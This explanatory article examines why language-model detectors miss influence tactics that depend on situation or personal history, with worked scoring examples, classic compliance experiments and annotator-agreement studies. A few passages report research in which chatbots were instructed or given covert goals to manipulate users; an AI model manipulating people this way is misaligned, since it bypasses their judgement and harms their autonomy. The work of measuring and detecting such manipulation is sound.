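# Why Language Models Miss Influence That Depends on Situation or Personal History

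## What context-dependent influence is and how detection is scored

Context-dependent influence is an attempt to change what someone thinks or does that an observer can recognise only by knowing more than the words used. For example, while two friends are clearing out a garage, one might hand the other an old guitar and say, "You said you cared about this." That is an ordinary remark, and perhaps a kind one. A fundraiser might say the same sentence to a passer-by who agreed two minutes ago that clean rivers matter but has just declined to sign up for a monthly donation. In that case it is a consistency tactic, meaning influence that uses a person's wish to act in line with what they have already said, done or agreed to. It counts as a tactic because the fundraiser asked for the earlier agreement and is now using it to support a request, and an observer can't learn this from the sentence alone.

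Researchers have begun to prompt or train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to label the influence a text contains. In *Unraveling SITT*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) tested models on 58 influence techniques and found that they had particular trouble with consistency tactics and with context modification, which changes the time, place, options or frame in which information appears but not the information itself. The researchers suggest that the models lacked contextual information, and they also call for larger datasets and further training. These explanations point to different remedies, and telling them apart requires clear definitions and a scoring method.

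### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Social influence is any process by which one person's words or acts change another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through communication and has an open aim. Manipulation is covert or deceptive influence that bypasses the target's judgement. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues draw similar distinctions. Coercion is different because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

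*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the words differently. It treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with "rational persuasion", which offers reasons and evidence that the target can scrutinise. A count of "persuasion" under this definition would include manipulation, so anyone comparing two detectors should check how each defines the terms before comparing their scores.

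*Must Read*, a survey of computational research on persuasion by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), cites a widely adopted definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in which persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone who remains free to choose. Detectors label attempts at persuasion and can rarely determine whether they succeeded, because a transcript often stops before the listener has decided anything. The difference matters in practice, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

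Covertness is central to definitions of manipulation written with AI in mind, but it is the most disputed part of the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, similarly defines it as covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. The fundraiser's sentence arguably belongs with them, since the passer-by can see exactly what the fundraiser wants. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, some treat pressure short of coercion as enough, and some accept either. Whether influence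 is manipulative can also depend on unstated details. For example, making a person feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

A detector can label techniques even if this dispute is unsettled. A technique is one specific way of influencing someone, and a category is a group of techniques that share a mechanism. Two annotators can agree that the fundraiser used a consistency technique but disagree about whether he or she manipulated anyone.

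### Situational and personal context

*Context in Communication* (Airenti, Cruciani and Plebe, 2017) describes context as what helps to interpret a communicative act beyond the spoken words. This ranges from the preceding turns of a conversation to the speakers' shared general knowledge. A narrower division is more useful for detecting influence.

Situational context is the facts about setting, timing, roles and available options that affect what an utterance does. Suppose someone on the telephone asks, "Would Tuesday or Thursday suit you?" What the question does depends on the speaker's calendar. If a clinic has only those two appointments left, the question is plain information. If a salesperson has the whole week free and offers only two days to keep the listener from considering "neither", the question is context modification.

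Personal context consists of facts about the speaker or listener, such as their relationship, past commitments, mood or beliefs. The passer-by's earlier "yes" is one such fact. One way to tell personal from situational context is to imagine a stranger in the listener's place. The calendar would be the same, but the stranger would not have given the earlier "yes". By this test, a manager's authority over staff is situational because any employee would face it, whereas a favour the manager once did for a particular employee is personal.

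Some evidence suggests that personal facts carry information that wording does not. Bozdag and colleagues report a 2018 study of religious and political debates in which people's prior beliefs often predicted persuasion better than the language of the arguments did. They also report a 2019 study in which adding the personality traits of authors and readers made persuasion detection significantly more accurate. Only the 2019 result bears directly on detectors, because the 2018 result concerns whether people were persuaded.

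Where the transcript begins also affects whether a case depends on unseen context. If the transcript includes the passer-by's "yes", the request and the refusal, the detector has the facts it needs, and a missed label suggests that it failed to connect them. But even a careful human reader would have to guess if the transcript began with "You said you cared about this".

### Detection as a labelling task

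The detector takes a text, usually a short dialogue, and assigns whichever labels apply from a fixed list of categories or techniques. A dialogue may deserve several labels or none, so the detector in effect makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing of a text with a label. For ten dialogues and three possible labels, it makes thirty decisions.

Researchers choose how long the list is. Akbulut and colleagues use 8 manipulative cues, *CogManip* has 15 strategies, and the 2025 test has 58 techniques in nine categories. Longer lists can separate mechanisms that shorter ones merge, but they leave fewer examples of each. In every case, human annotators label the same texts, and scoring treats their labels as correct.

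The ten invented dialogues below use three category labels: emotions (influence that works by arousing a feeling), consistency and context modification.

| | Dialogue | Annotators' labels | Detector's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An insurance agent describes a family left with nothing | emotions | emotions |
| 2 | A mother says she will cry if her son misses the holiday | emotions | emotions |
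| 3 | A fundraiser recalls an earlier "yes" and describes dying fish | emotions, consistency | emotions |
| 4 | A man shames his flatmate into staying at home | emotions | emotions |
| 5 | A seller hides the cheapest plan and warns of regret | emotions, context modification | emotions |
| 6 | "You watered my plants, so you'll take the dog too" | consistency | consistency |
| 7 | "You said you cared about this", after a refusal | consistency | none |
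| 8 | A worried cousin asks in January for help with a move in August | context modification | emotions |
| 9 | Two colleagues compare bus times | none | none |
| 10 | "You said you cared about this", with an old guitar | none | consistency |

### Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard similarity

Every decision falls into one of four groups. The 6 true positives (tp) are labels that both the detector and the annotators gave. The 2 false positives (fp) are labels that only the detector gave: "emotions" in dialogue 8 and "consistency" in dialogue 10. The 4 false negatives (fn) are labels that only the annotators gave, in dialogues 3, 5, 7 and 8. The other 18 decisions are true negatives, where neither gave the label. The formulas follow *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

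Precision is the share of the detector's positive labels that are correct:

precision = tp / (tp + fp) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Recall is the share of the true cases that the detector finds:

recall = tp / (tp + fn) = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

Jaccard similarity is the size of the overlap between the two sets of labels divided by the size of their union:

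Jaccard = tp / (tp + fp + fn) = 6 / 12 = 0.50

The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. A detector that gave all three labels to all ten dialogues would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 10 / 30, or 0.33. The ordinary average of the two is 0.67, while F1 is 0.50. Even 0.50 is high for a detector that ignores the text, and it reaches that score only because the labels are common in this small set. With rarer labels, the same strategy would score far lower.

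Reporting both F1 and Jaccard similarity adds no information when they come from the same counts, because F1 = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard). Some scorers compute Jaccard similarity for each dialogue and average the results, which can give a different figure. They need a rule for dialogue 9, where both sets are empty and the formula divides zero by zero. Counting that dialogue as 0 gives an average of 0.50, and counting it as 1 gives 0.60.

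Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure here. The invented detector is right in 24 of 30 decisions, or 80%, but a detector that never gave any label would still be right in 20. The problem grows as labels become rarer. In an example from Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of text classification*, a class covers 1% of documents, so always answering "no" is 99% accurate. The four formulas above don't reward always answering "no" because none of them counts true negatives.

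Separate scores for each label look quite different from the pooled ones.

| Label | tp | fp | fn | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Context modification | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All labels pooled | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

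(The detector never gave the label "context modification", so its precision there is zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn counts as 0.)

The last row is a micro-average, which adds up the counts for all labels and then applies each formula once. Common labels therefore dominate it. Here the five emotional cases raise F1 to 0.67, although the detector found only one of the five consistency and context modification labels. A macro-average, the plain mean of the scores for each label, gives an F1 of 0.44. Stanford NLP recommends macro-averages for judging how well a classifier does on small classes.

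### Who needs such detectors

AI auditors need to know how often a model tries to manipulate its users, but they have far more conversations than they can read. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check Gemini 3 Pro's replies in conversations about public policy. The checking model found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal.

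The accuracy of these rates depends on the detector. The number of true cases equals the number of labels the detector gives, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall. In the invented set, that is 8 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 10. An auditor can correct a raw count this way if precision and recall on the new conversations match those from the validation set, which is a lot to assume. The detector that Akbulut and colleagues used had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938 on clear examples, but its precision fell to 0.699 on a set chosen to contain many edge cases. Their list of cues also includes no consistency tactic, so these figures don't measure how well the detector would find one.

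People who protect users from fraud or coercion need a warning during the conversation. Bozdag and colleagues describe a classifier for chat-based social engineering, in which an attacker talks someone into giving up information or access. Its training data was labelled with a standard set of persuasion principles, including consistency. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested live warnings on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not. The warnings named the tactics, explained them and disclosed the chatbot's hidden incentives, so the result can't be attributed to the tactic labels alone.

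A detector with low recall misses frauds and leaves people exposed to them. One with low precision raises false alarms, such as a warning about the friend with the guitar. Smith and colleagues caution that poorly calibrated warnings may make users too sceptical of AI-mediated information in general.

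## Working out what information each technique requires

To distinguish the friend with the guitar from the fundraiser, a detector needs information showing whether the speaker is using an earlier "yes" to support a request. Every technique has a deciding fact like this, and if that fact were different, the same words would deserve another label or none. Anyone testing a detector should therefore identify each technique's deciding fact and check whether it is in the sentence itself, earlier in the dialogue, or outside the text.

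### The fifteen techniques

The taxonomy of Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues has seven context-modification techniques and eight consistency techniques. The researchers chose techniques partly because they expected language models could detect them in text, but for several of these fifteen, the text often lacks the fact needed to tell whether the technique was used. In the table below, the third column follows the researchers' definitions and examples, and the last column is an inference from them.

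| Technique | Category | Deciding fact | Where it usually lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Context | The speaker picks one of several ways to put the same information, and the choice favours one decision | In the sentence ("90% success" implies 10% failure) |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | Context | The speaker confused the listener before making the pitch | Earlier in the dialogue |
| Asking well in advance | Context | A long time separates the request from the task | In the sentence if it gives the interval ("in eight months"), outside if it gives only a date |
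| Meeting face to face | Context | The speaker arranged to ask in person | Outside, unless the dialogue includes the invitation |
| Unavailability | Context | The speaker stresses that time or supply is short | In the sentence |
| Goal progress | Context | The speaker stresses that the goal is close | In the sentence |
| Limited choice | Context | The speaker leaves out options that the listener has | Outside |
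| That's-not-all | Consistency | The speaker reveals the benefits of an offer bit by bit | In the sentence, or in the one before it |
| Default settings | Consistency | One outcome follows if the listener does nothing | Outside, unless the speaker mentions it |
| Inducing commitment | Consistency | The speaker got the listener to take a small step that makes refusal harder | Earlier in the dialogue |
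| Low ball | Consistency | The listener accepted better terms than the ones now on offer | Earlier in the dialogue |
| Foot-in-the-door | Consistency | The listener has already granted a smaller request | Earlier in the dialogue, or outside if days have passed |
| Four walls | Consistency | The listener's answers to earlier questions make refusal look inconsistent | Earlier in the dialogue |
| Even a penny helps | Consistency | The speaker says that a tiny contribution is enough | In the sentence |
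| Public commitment | Consistency | Other people know about the listener's promise | Outside, unless someone mentions them |

Six of the fifteen techniques can usually be identified from the sentence alone, five require an earlier turn, and four require information outside the text. The two categories therefore vary more than the label "context-dependent" suggests. A lack of context could explain why a detector misses a default setting, but it doesn't explain well why one would miss "Hurry, the promotion ends on 14 July".

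Meeting face to face is the hardest case. The researchers' example is a polite request for help with a report, followed by a friendly yes. Nothing in the exchange shows that the two people are in the same room, so a reader who didn't already know which technique it illustrated would have little reason to choose this one.

General knowledge sometimes supplies the missing information. The example for limited choice invites people to save the planet either by planting a tree or by paying 20 zloty for a seedling, and any reader knows that they could also do neither or help in some other way. The technique is harder to detect when the salesperson offers Tuesday or Thursday, because nobody can work out from general knowledge whether other days are free.

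An observer can label some techniques without knowing whether the speaker is being honest. A shop that stresses that time is short is using unavailability, whether its deadline is real or invented. The observer would need to know about the shop's plans only to judge whether the claim is deceptive. Similarly, a guide who tells tired walkers that the summit is only a few hundred metres away is using goal progress, whether or not that is true.

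A few definitions leave unclear which fact decides whether the technique is present. Inducing commitment is defined as getting someone to declare something publicly, but in the example a shop assistant only invites a customer to try on a jacket. The example for public commitment is a person who announces on social media that they will exercise every day for a month. Nobody else prompts the announcement, so it isn't clear who is influencing whom. A detector could label the same dialogue differently depending on whether it follows the definition or the example.

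The boundaries between categories cause a similar problem. "That's-not-all" and "even a penny helps" both belong to the consistency category, although neither requires the listener to have said or done anything beforehand. The taxonomy places "induction of hypocrisy", in which a speaker obtains a statement of someone's views and then shows that their behaviour contradicts it, under biased presentation of information. A fundraiser who says "You said you cared about this" after a refusal is doing something very similar. A detector that chose the information category for this sentence would get no credit for consistency, even though its choice would be reasonable.

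The examples also tend to include a narrator. In the disrupt-then-reframe example, a salesperson keeps changing their opinion of several phones, and the narrator then reports that the customer has become confused and easier to persuade. In the low-ball example, a colleague asks for five minutes of help, and the narrator explains that the work takes longer and that "you feel obliged" to finish it. The models' prompts included definitions and examples like these. A real transcript has no narrator, so a model that learns a technique from such an example may look for a statement that the transcript will never contain.

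### Foot-in-the-door and low ball

Each of the classic experiments on compliance changed one factor and held the rest constant, so they show what information a detector would need.

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original foot-in-the-door experiment in 1966. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later, they asked the women to let a team of five or six men into the house for two hours to list all the household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the larger request.

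Another group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. In that group, 33% later agreed to the visit. This suggests that doing the small favour matters more than promising it, although with 36 women in each group, the difference between 53% and 33% could be due to chance.

All of these women received the same large request, but a telephone call three days earlier distinguished the groups. The transcript of the second call alone would contain an odd and rather intrusive request, with nothing to mark it as the second step of a sequence. The neighbour in the taxonomy's example also waits "some time" between asking for help with the flowers and asking for help with a pet. A detector can therefore identify foot-in-the-door from a single conversation only if the speaker makes both requests in it or mentions the earlier favour.

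The low-ball technique looks similar but is easier to observe. In 1978 Robert Cialdini and three colleagues reported an experiment in which they telephoned students and asked them to join a study at seven in the morning. Some students heard the starting time before they decided, and 31% agreed. Others heard it only after they had said yes, and 56% of them still agreed to come. On the morning of the study, 53% of the second group turned up, compared with 24% of the first.

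Both groups learned the same facts in a single call, but in a different order. A detector with the whole transcript has all the information it needs, as long as it detects that the students agreed before they knew the drawback. A detector that reads one sentence at a time would miss this, because each sentence in the call is harmless on its own.

In their review of research on the low-ball technique, Burger and Caputo (2015) describe a car salesperson who agrees on a price and then claims to discover that the car must cost $500 more. They consider three explanations for why customers still tend to buy and conclude that all three probably contribute. Detecting the technique doesn't require knowing which explanation is right, since the sequence of events is the same under each.

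The quotation marks around "discovers" raise a more practical problem, because an honest correction of a real mistake would produce the same transcript as a planned one. The taxonomy's definition covers both, since it requires only that the offer gets worse after the listener accepts it. If a research team required low ball to be deliberate, the deciding fact would be the salesperson's intention, which isn't in the dialogue. The wording of a definition can therefore move a technique from one row of the table's last column to another before anyone has chosen a model.

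### Framing

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% preferred the certain option.

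Another 155 students read descriptions of the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain option, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% preferred the certain option, although the outcomes were identical.

Each group saw only one wording, and so does a detector. It can, however, work out the other by subtraction, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The text therefore implies the deciding fact without stating it, but only because it gives the total. If an official said that a programme would save 200 people and left out the 600, the detector could not work out how many would die.

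Later experiments usually find a weaker version of the same effect. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) cites a 2014 project in which 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect between 53% and 67% as large as the original. Gaines also ran a version about COVID-19 with 1,000 American respondents in autumn 2020. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

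That result is unusual. Gaines compared it with 11 other estimates from the pandemic, and most were at least as large as the 2014 figure, though none matched the original. His version also repeated the number 600 when describing the lives saved, which accidentally made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected outcome. He doubts that this explains the result, because the answers to the version about deaths departed most from the 1981 data.

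Part of the effect seems to come from what each description leaves out. "200 people will be saved" mentions only the good outcome, and "400 people will die" mentions only the bad one. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 variants of the problem and concluded that such mismatches are partly responsible. However, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that some of the effect remains when both versions describe the options in full.

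When a speaker leaves out one of the two outcomes, the omission is a good clue for a detector because it is visible in the text. A detector that relied on this clue alone would miss speakers who mention both outcomes but present them as gains or as losses. It might also choose the wrong label, because a warning about 400 deaths could reasonably be classified as valence framing, a separate technique that stresses what people stand to lose. The taxonomy places valence framing under biased information.

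### Defaults

A default is the outcome that follows if a person does nothing. In the best-known experiment on defaults, from 2003, 161 people imagined that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state enrolled everyone unless they opted out, 82% ended up as donors, compared with 42% when they had to opt in.

In *Defaults versus framing*, a preregistered study, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller. Under the opt-out rule, 73.5% became donors, compared with 62.5% under the opt-in rule and 69.7% when people had to choose without a default.

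In this scenario the researchers told participants what the default was, so a detector given the text would have that information too. The same team also repeated a 2002 experiment that presented the default differently. At the end of a health survey, participants saw the line "Notify me about more health surveys", followed by "Yes" and "No". The form had already selected "Yes" for some participants, "No" for others, and neither for the rest.

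All three versions of the form showed the same words on the screen. A plain-text copy would not show which button was selected, so a detector would receive three identical inputs. No detector could label all three correctly, because two versions use a default and one does not.

This second replication did not find the overall default effect that the 2002 experiment had reported. With the wording above, 93.1% of people agreed to be contacted when "Yes" was already selected, 88.6% when "No" was, and 93.4% when neither was. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The pattern reversed for other participants, who saw a negative wording of the question, and across both wordings the default made almost no difference. But a detector labels attempts at influence, and a preselected answer is the same attempt whether or not many people give in to it.

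### The limit on text-only detection

The three forms illustrate a general limit. If a label depends on a fact that is not in the text, identical texts can have different labels, and a detector given only the text cannot distinguish them.

Suppose that 100 transcripts each consist of the single line "You said you cared about this". In 30 of them the speaker is using an earlier "yes" to press a request, as the fundraiser did. In the other 70 the speaker is making an ordinary remark, as the friend with the guitar was. A detector that labels all 100 as consistency tactics finds every true case but is wrong about the other 70:

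precision = 30 / 100 = 0.30

recall = 30 / 30 = 1.00

F1 = 2 × 0.30 × 1.00 / (0.30 + 1.00) = 0.46

No rule that sees only the text does better on average. Since the transcripts are identical, any rule that treats them differently is choosing at random. If it labels k of them as positive, about 30% of those labels will be correct, which gives 0.3k true positives. F1 is also equal to twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the labels given and the true cases, so here its average value is:

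F1 = 2 × 0.3k / (k + 30) = 0.6k / (k + 30)

The value is 0.30 when the detector labels 30 transcripts, 0.38 when it labels 50 and 0.46 when it labels all 100. It rises with every extra label, so labelling everything is the best available strategy. A lucky guesser might beat 0.46 once, but not consistently.

A more capable model would have the same limit. Training on thousands of similar lines could teach it that about 30% of them are tactics, but not which ones. Longer reasoning wouldn't help either, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

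The highest possible F1 depends on how common the true cases are. If they make up a share p of the identical texts, it is 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.18 when 10% of the texts are true cases and 0.67 when half are. An F1 of 0.46 can therefore be the best possible result on one set of texts and a poor result on another.

Labelling everything maximises F1 here, but a system that warned users on this basis would raise 70 false alarms for every 30 correct warnings.

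Real collections mix ambiguous texts with clear ones, and this can reverse which strategy scores higher. Suppose we add 100 transcripts that show whether the earlier "yes" occurred to the same 100 ambiguous ones. Suppose also that 30 of the added transcripts are true cases and that the detector judges all 100 of them correctly. If it leaves the ambiguous transcripts unlabelled, it finds 30 of the 60 true cases with no false positives, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. If it also labels all the ambiguous ones as true cases, it finds all 60 but adds 70 false positives, and its F1 falls to 0.63.

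An extra label raises F1 only if its chance of being correct is more than half of the detector's current F1. A 30% chance was enough when the ambiguous transcripts stood alone, because half of 0.46 is 0.23, but it is too low once the clear cases have brought F1 to 0.67. Even a detector that reads perfectly can have high precision and low recall when half of the true cases depend on facts it doesn't have, though this pattern may look like excessive caution.

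In practice two texts are rarely identical, and small differences in wording can make one situation more likely than another. A line that ends "so can I put you down for ten pounds a month?" is much more likely to come from a fundraiser than from a friend clearing out a garage. The limit therefore depends on how much uncertainty remains after the detector has used all the evidence in the text. Nobody can calculate this limit exactly for a real collection of texts, but a researcher can estimate it by checking how often people who know the full situation give different labels to texts that look alike.

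### Missing information and missing inference

A detector can miss a technique because the text lacks the necessary information, as with the preselected button, or because the model doesn't infer the label from information that is there.

A model can miss the low-ball technique either because it fails to make an inference or because the transcript lacks the necessary information. Suppose a colleague asks, "Could you help me with some slides? It'll take five minutes." The listener agrees, and the colleague replies, "Great, there are sixty of them and I need them tonight." This dialogue contains enough information, but the model has to infer that sixty slides will take far longer than five minutes and that the colleague revealed the number only after getting a yes. A model that finds no influence here has failed to make that inference. If the transcript started at "there are sixty of them",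 it would omit the five-minute estimate and the listener's agreement, which the model needs to identify the technique.

The four walls technique almost always tests a model's inference. In the taxonomy's example, a manager asks Anita whether she cares about promotion, then whether she wants to show her skill at analysing market data. After she says yes to both, the manager asks her to take on a new task that needs that skill. Each question is harmless by itself, but together her answers make it hard to refuse. A model can recognise the technique without knowing anything else about Anita, her manager or their office.

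One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask a careful reader to point to the words that settle the label. If the reader can do so, a model that misses the label has failed to draw an inference. This is still true when the inference requires general knowledge. For example, a reader who supplies the unstated option of not planting a tree is using common knowledge, which a model's training data will also have covered. If the reader can only describe what probably happened before the transcript began, information is missing, and a better model would at most make a better guess.

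Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues do not separate missing information from difficulty with inference when they explain why models struggled with these categories. They suggest that context modification requires information that people deduce from their own knowledge, and that consistency requires a grasp of personal context that people have intuitively. They also acknowledge that text may not capture a speaker's real emotions or current mood. This last point concerns missing information, while the other two mostly concern inference, since people can deduce something from a dialogue only if it gives them enough information.

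The annotators labelled written dialogues and, like the models, had no recording of the scene and no information about the speakers' past. When they correctly recognised a technique, they must have relied on the words and general knowledge, and a model that missed it had the same words. If the words were not enough, the annotators were guessing too, so a model can lose points for not making the same guess, even if a witness to the conversation would have agreed with the model.

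## Setting the labels and measuring how well people agree

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that people grasp personal context intuitively. If so, annotators who label the same dialogue independently should mostly choose the same techniques. In data that several of the same researchers collected later, annotators often chose different ones.

### Five readings of each text

*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) presents 1,021 Polish texts, most of which show someone trying to influence a teenager. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote them from 330 combinations of topic, relationship, setting, goal and technique. Annotators then checked whether the texts sounded realistic and adjusted 563 of them.

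Twenty-five people labelled the results: five teenagers (all aged 18 or 19), five parents of teenagers, five teachers, five psychologists and five communication experts. One person from each group read each text and chose any number of techniques from a list of 20.

In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba not to wear ripped jeans to school. He replies that everyone wears them, and she warns that nobody will take him seriously later. A teenage annotator and a communication expert both chose "anticipatory regret" and "that's how we do it here". The teenager added "fear and anxiety" and "similarity", while the expert added "everyone knows it". They shared two of the five labels, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. The expert commented that "everyone knows it" referred to Kuba's reply, not to anything his mother said, which explains part of the difference. The two may have disagreed more about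 whose influence to label than about the conversation itself.

This pair was slightly closer than average. Across 10,190 pairs of annotations, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.359. Two people who each choose two techniques and have one in common would score 0.33. The annotators also differed when rating, on a five-point scale, how clearly influence was present. Their weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.414, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

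None of the 20 techniques comes from the context modification or consistency categories. The researchers picked techniques that teenagers are likely to meet, such as flattery, guilt and appeals to the group. People might agree even less about default settings or limited choice, where the deciding fact is often outside the text, but we can't tell from this dataset.

However, the texts leave out some background, because the researchers asked for dialogue that sounded like a fragment from the middle of a conversation, with part of the context implied. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information. In 100 of the texts, the teenager retells the episode and describes the setting. Comparing agreement on these with agreement on the rest would be an easy check, although agreement could also be higher on these texts because a narrator who reports feeling pressured reveals part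 of the answer.

### Labelling the same texts twice

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed the same 25 people through the work. Each person labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

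Here the disagreement between two sets of labels is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. Observed disagreement is the average between people who labelled the same text, and expected disagreement is the average between sets of labels drawn at random from the whole collection. For example, a mean similarity of 0.359 gives an observed disagreement of 0.641. If random pairs had a mean similarity of 0.06, the expected disagreement would be 0.94, and alpha would be 1 − 0.641 / 0.94 = 0.32.

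The actual results were close to that:

| Annotators | Agreement with each other, first round | Agreement with each other, second round | Agreement with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists and communication experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Teenagers, parents and teachers | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

The overall rise in agreement from 0.319 to 0.327 was not statistically significant. The annotators' average confidence rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and the time they spent on each text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Since they became more confident without agreeing noticeably more, an annotator's confidence is weak evidence that a label is right.

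Different perspectives can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also disagreed with themselves a few weeks later (last column of the table). On average they kept about 65% of their technique labels, although the total number of labels barely changed (1,821 in the first round and 1,816 in the second).

Annotators' labels were much more stable for some techniques than for others. Annotators kept 75% of their labels for door-in-the-face, in which a speaker makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Readers must connect two turns to recognise it, so a technique that depends on an earlier turn is not necessarily hard to label when the text includes that turn. Annotators kept only 40.8% of their labels for liking, which works through sympathy or closeness. They often replaced it with the technique called "labelling", which means telling people what kind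 of person they are.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret such replacements as a move from broad impressions to more specific techniques. The changes look systematic, since labelling gained 46.4% overall and liking lost 25.2%. But the researchers had no independent set of correct answers, so they could not show that the later labels were better.

They also interviewed five annotators, one from each group. In describing how their readings had changed, these annotators mentioned reconstructing additional context, reinterpreting irony as manipulation and finding hidden intent in statements that had seemed neutral. The texts were the same each time, so the annotators may have noticed clues they had missed, or they may have imagined a background that the text didn't support. We can't tell which from the interviews. People evidently supply context when they read these texts, but the results give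 little reason to think they all supply the same context.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Changing the labels can raise agreement between annotators. For *Persuasion detection in conversation*, Gilbert (2010) built an early collection of 37 hostage-negotiation transcripts labelled with Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, which include consistency, authority and scarcity. Agreement (kappa) averaged about 0.41 on the longer transcripts. The annotators then removed some categories and added "other" for persuasion that fitted none of the principles, and kappa rose to 0.78.

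According to AcaWiki's summary of this work, *Persuasion detection in conversation*, one of the categories they dropped was "reason", which had been hard to annotate. They also improved the definitions and examples, so it is unclear how much of the rise in agreement came from better instructions and how much from dropping a difficult category.

Raw agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when a label is rare, so agreement on material like this needs to be corrected for chance. AcaWiki's *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*, a summary of the published version of the collection, reports 18,847 utterances, of which fewer than 12% were persuasive.

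*Believe Me—We Can Do This!* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2011) applied some of the same principles to blog posts. In a pilot, agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.4, partly because it was often unclear whether an author meant to persuade. The researchers then told annotators to count only "blatant persuasion", where the author makes the intention clear. Agreement on whether a post was persuasive then reached an alpha of 0.84.

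Alpha was also 0.84 for consistency, which the researchers defined as mentioning promises or commitments. A reader can check for that in the sentence itself, so "You promised to bring the tent" gets the same label whether a friend is going through a packing list or using the promise to get a bigger favour. The high agreement shows that people can find mentions of commitments, but they may still find it hard to tell when someone is exploiting one.

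*Decoding Influence Narratives* (Chee, Rubini and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 20 techniques for tweets about terrorist attacks, which excludes techniques that require outside knowledge, such as the straw man. That makes sense for tweets from many countries, but a test of context-dependent influence with the same rule would leave out many of the cases it is meant to measure. On 300 tweets that the researchers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.64 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also corrects for chance.

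Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, compared agreement with correctness directly. Their annotators first worked alone, looking for 22 persuasion techniques in memes, and then discussed their answers with a colleague to reach a joint one. Each week an expert relabelled 100 of the finished memes.

Agreement between annotators did not reliably rise or fall with their agreement with the expert. The comparison covers only about a dozen weekly sessions, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also treats the expert's labels as correct, although the team had informally checked only a sample of them. Still, the expert found 1,102 labels that the annotators had missed, 706 that they had given wrongly, and 193 for which they had marked the right passage but chosen the wrong technique. When two annotators miss the same tactic or make the same wrong guess,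 their shared error counts as agreement.

### Choosing annotators and combining their answers

In the Polish study, the psychologists and communication experts agreed more with each other and with their own earlier labels than the other groups did. They are the natural choice for judging whether a dialogue meets a technique's definition. But there were only ten of them, and people with similar training may make similar mistakes.

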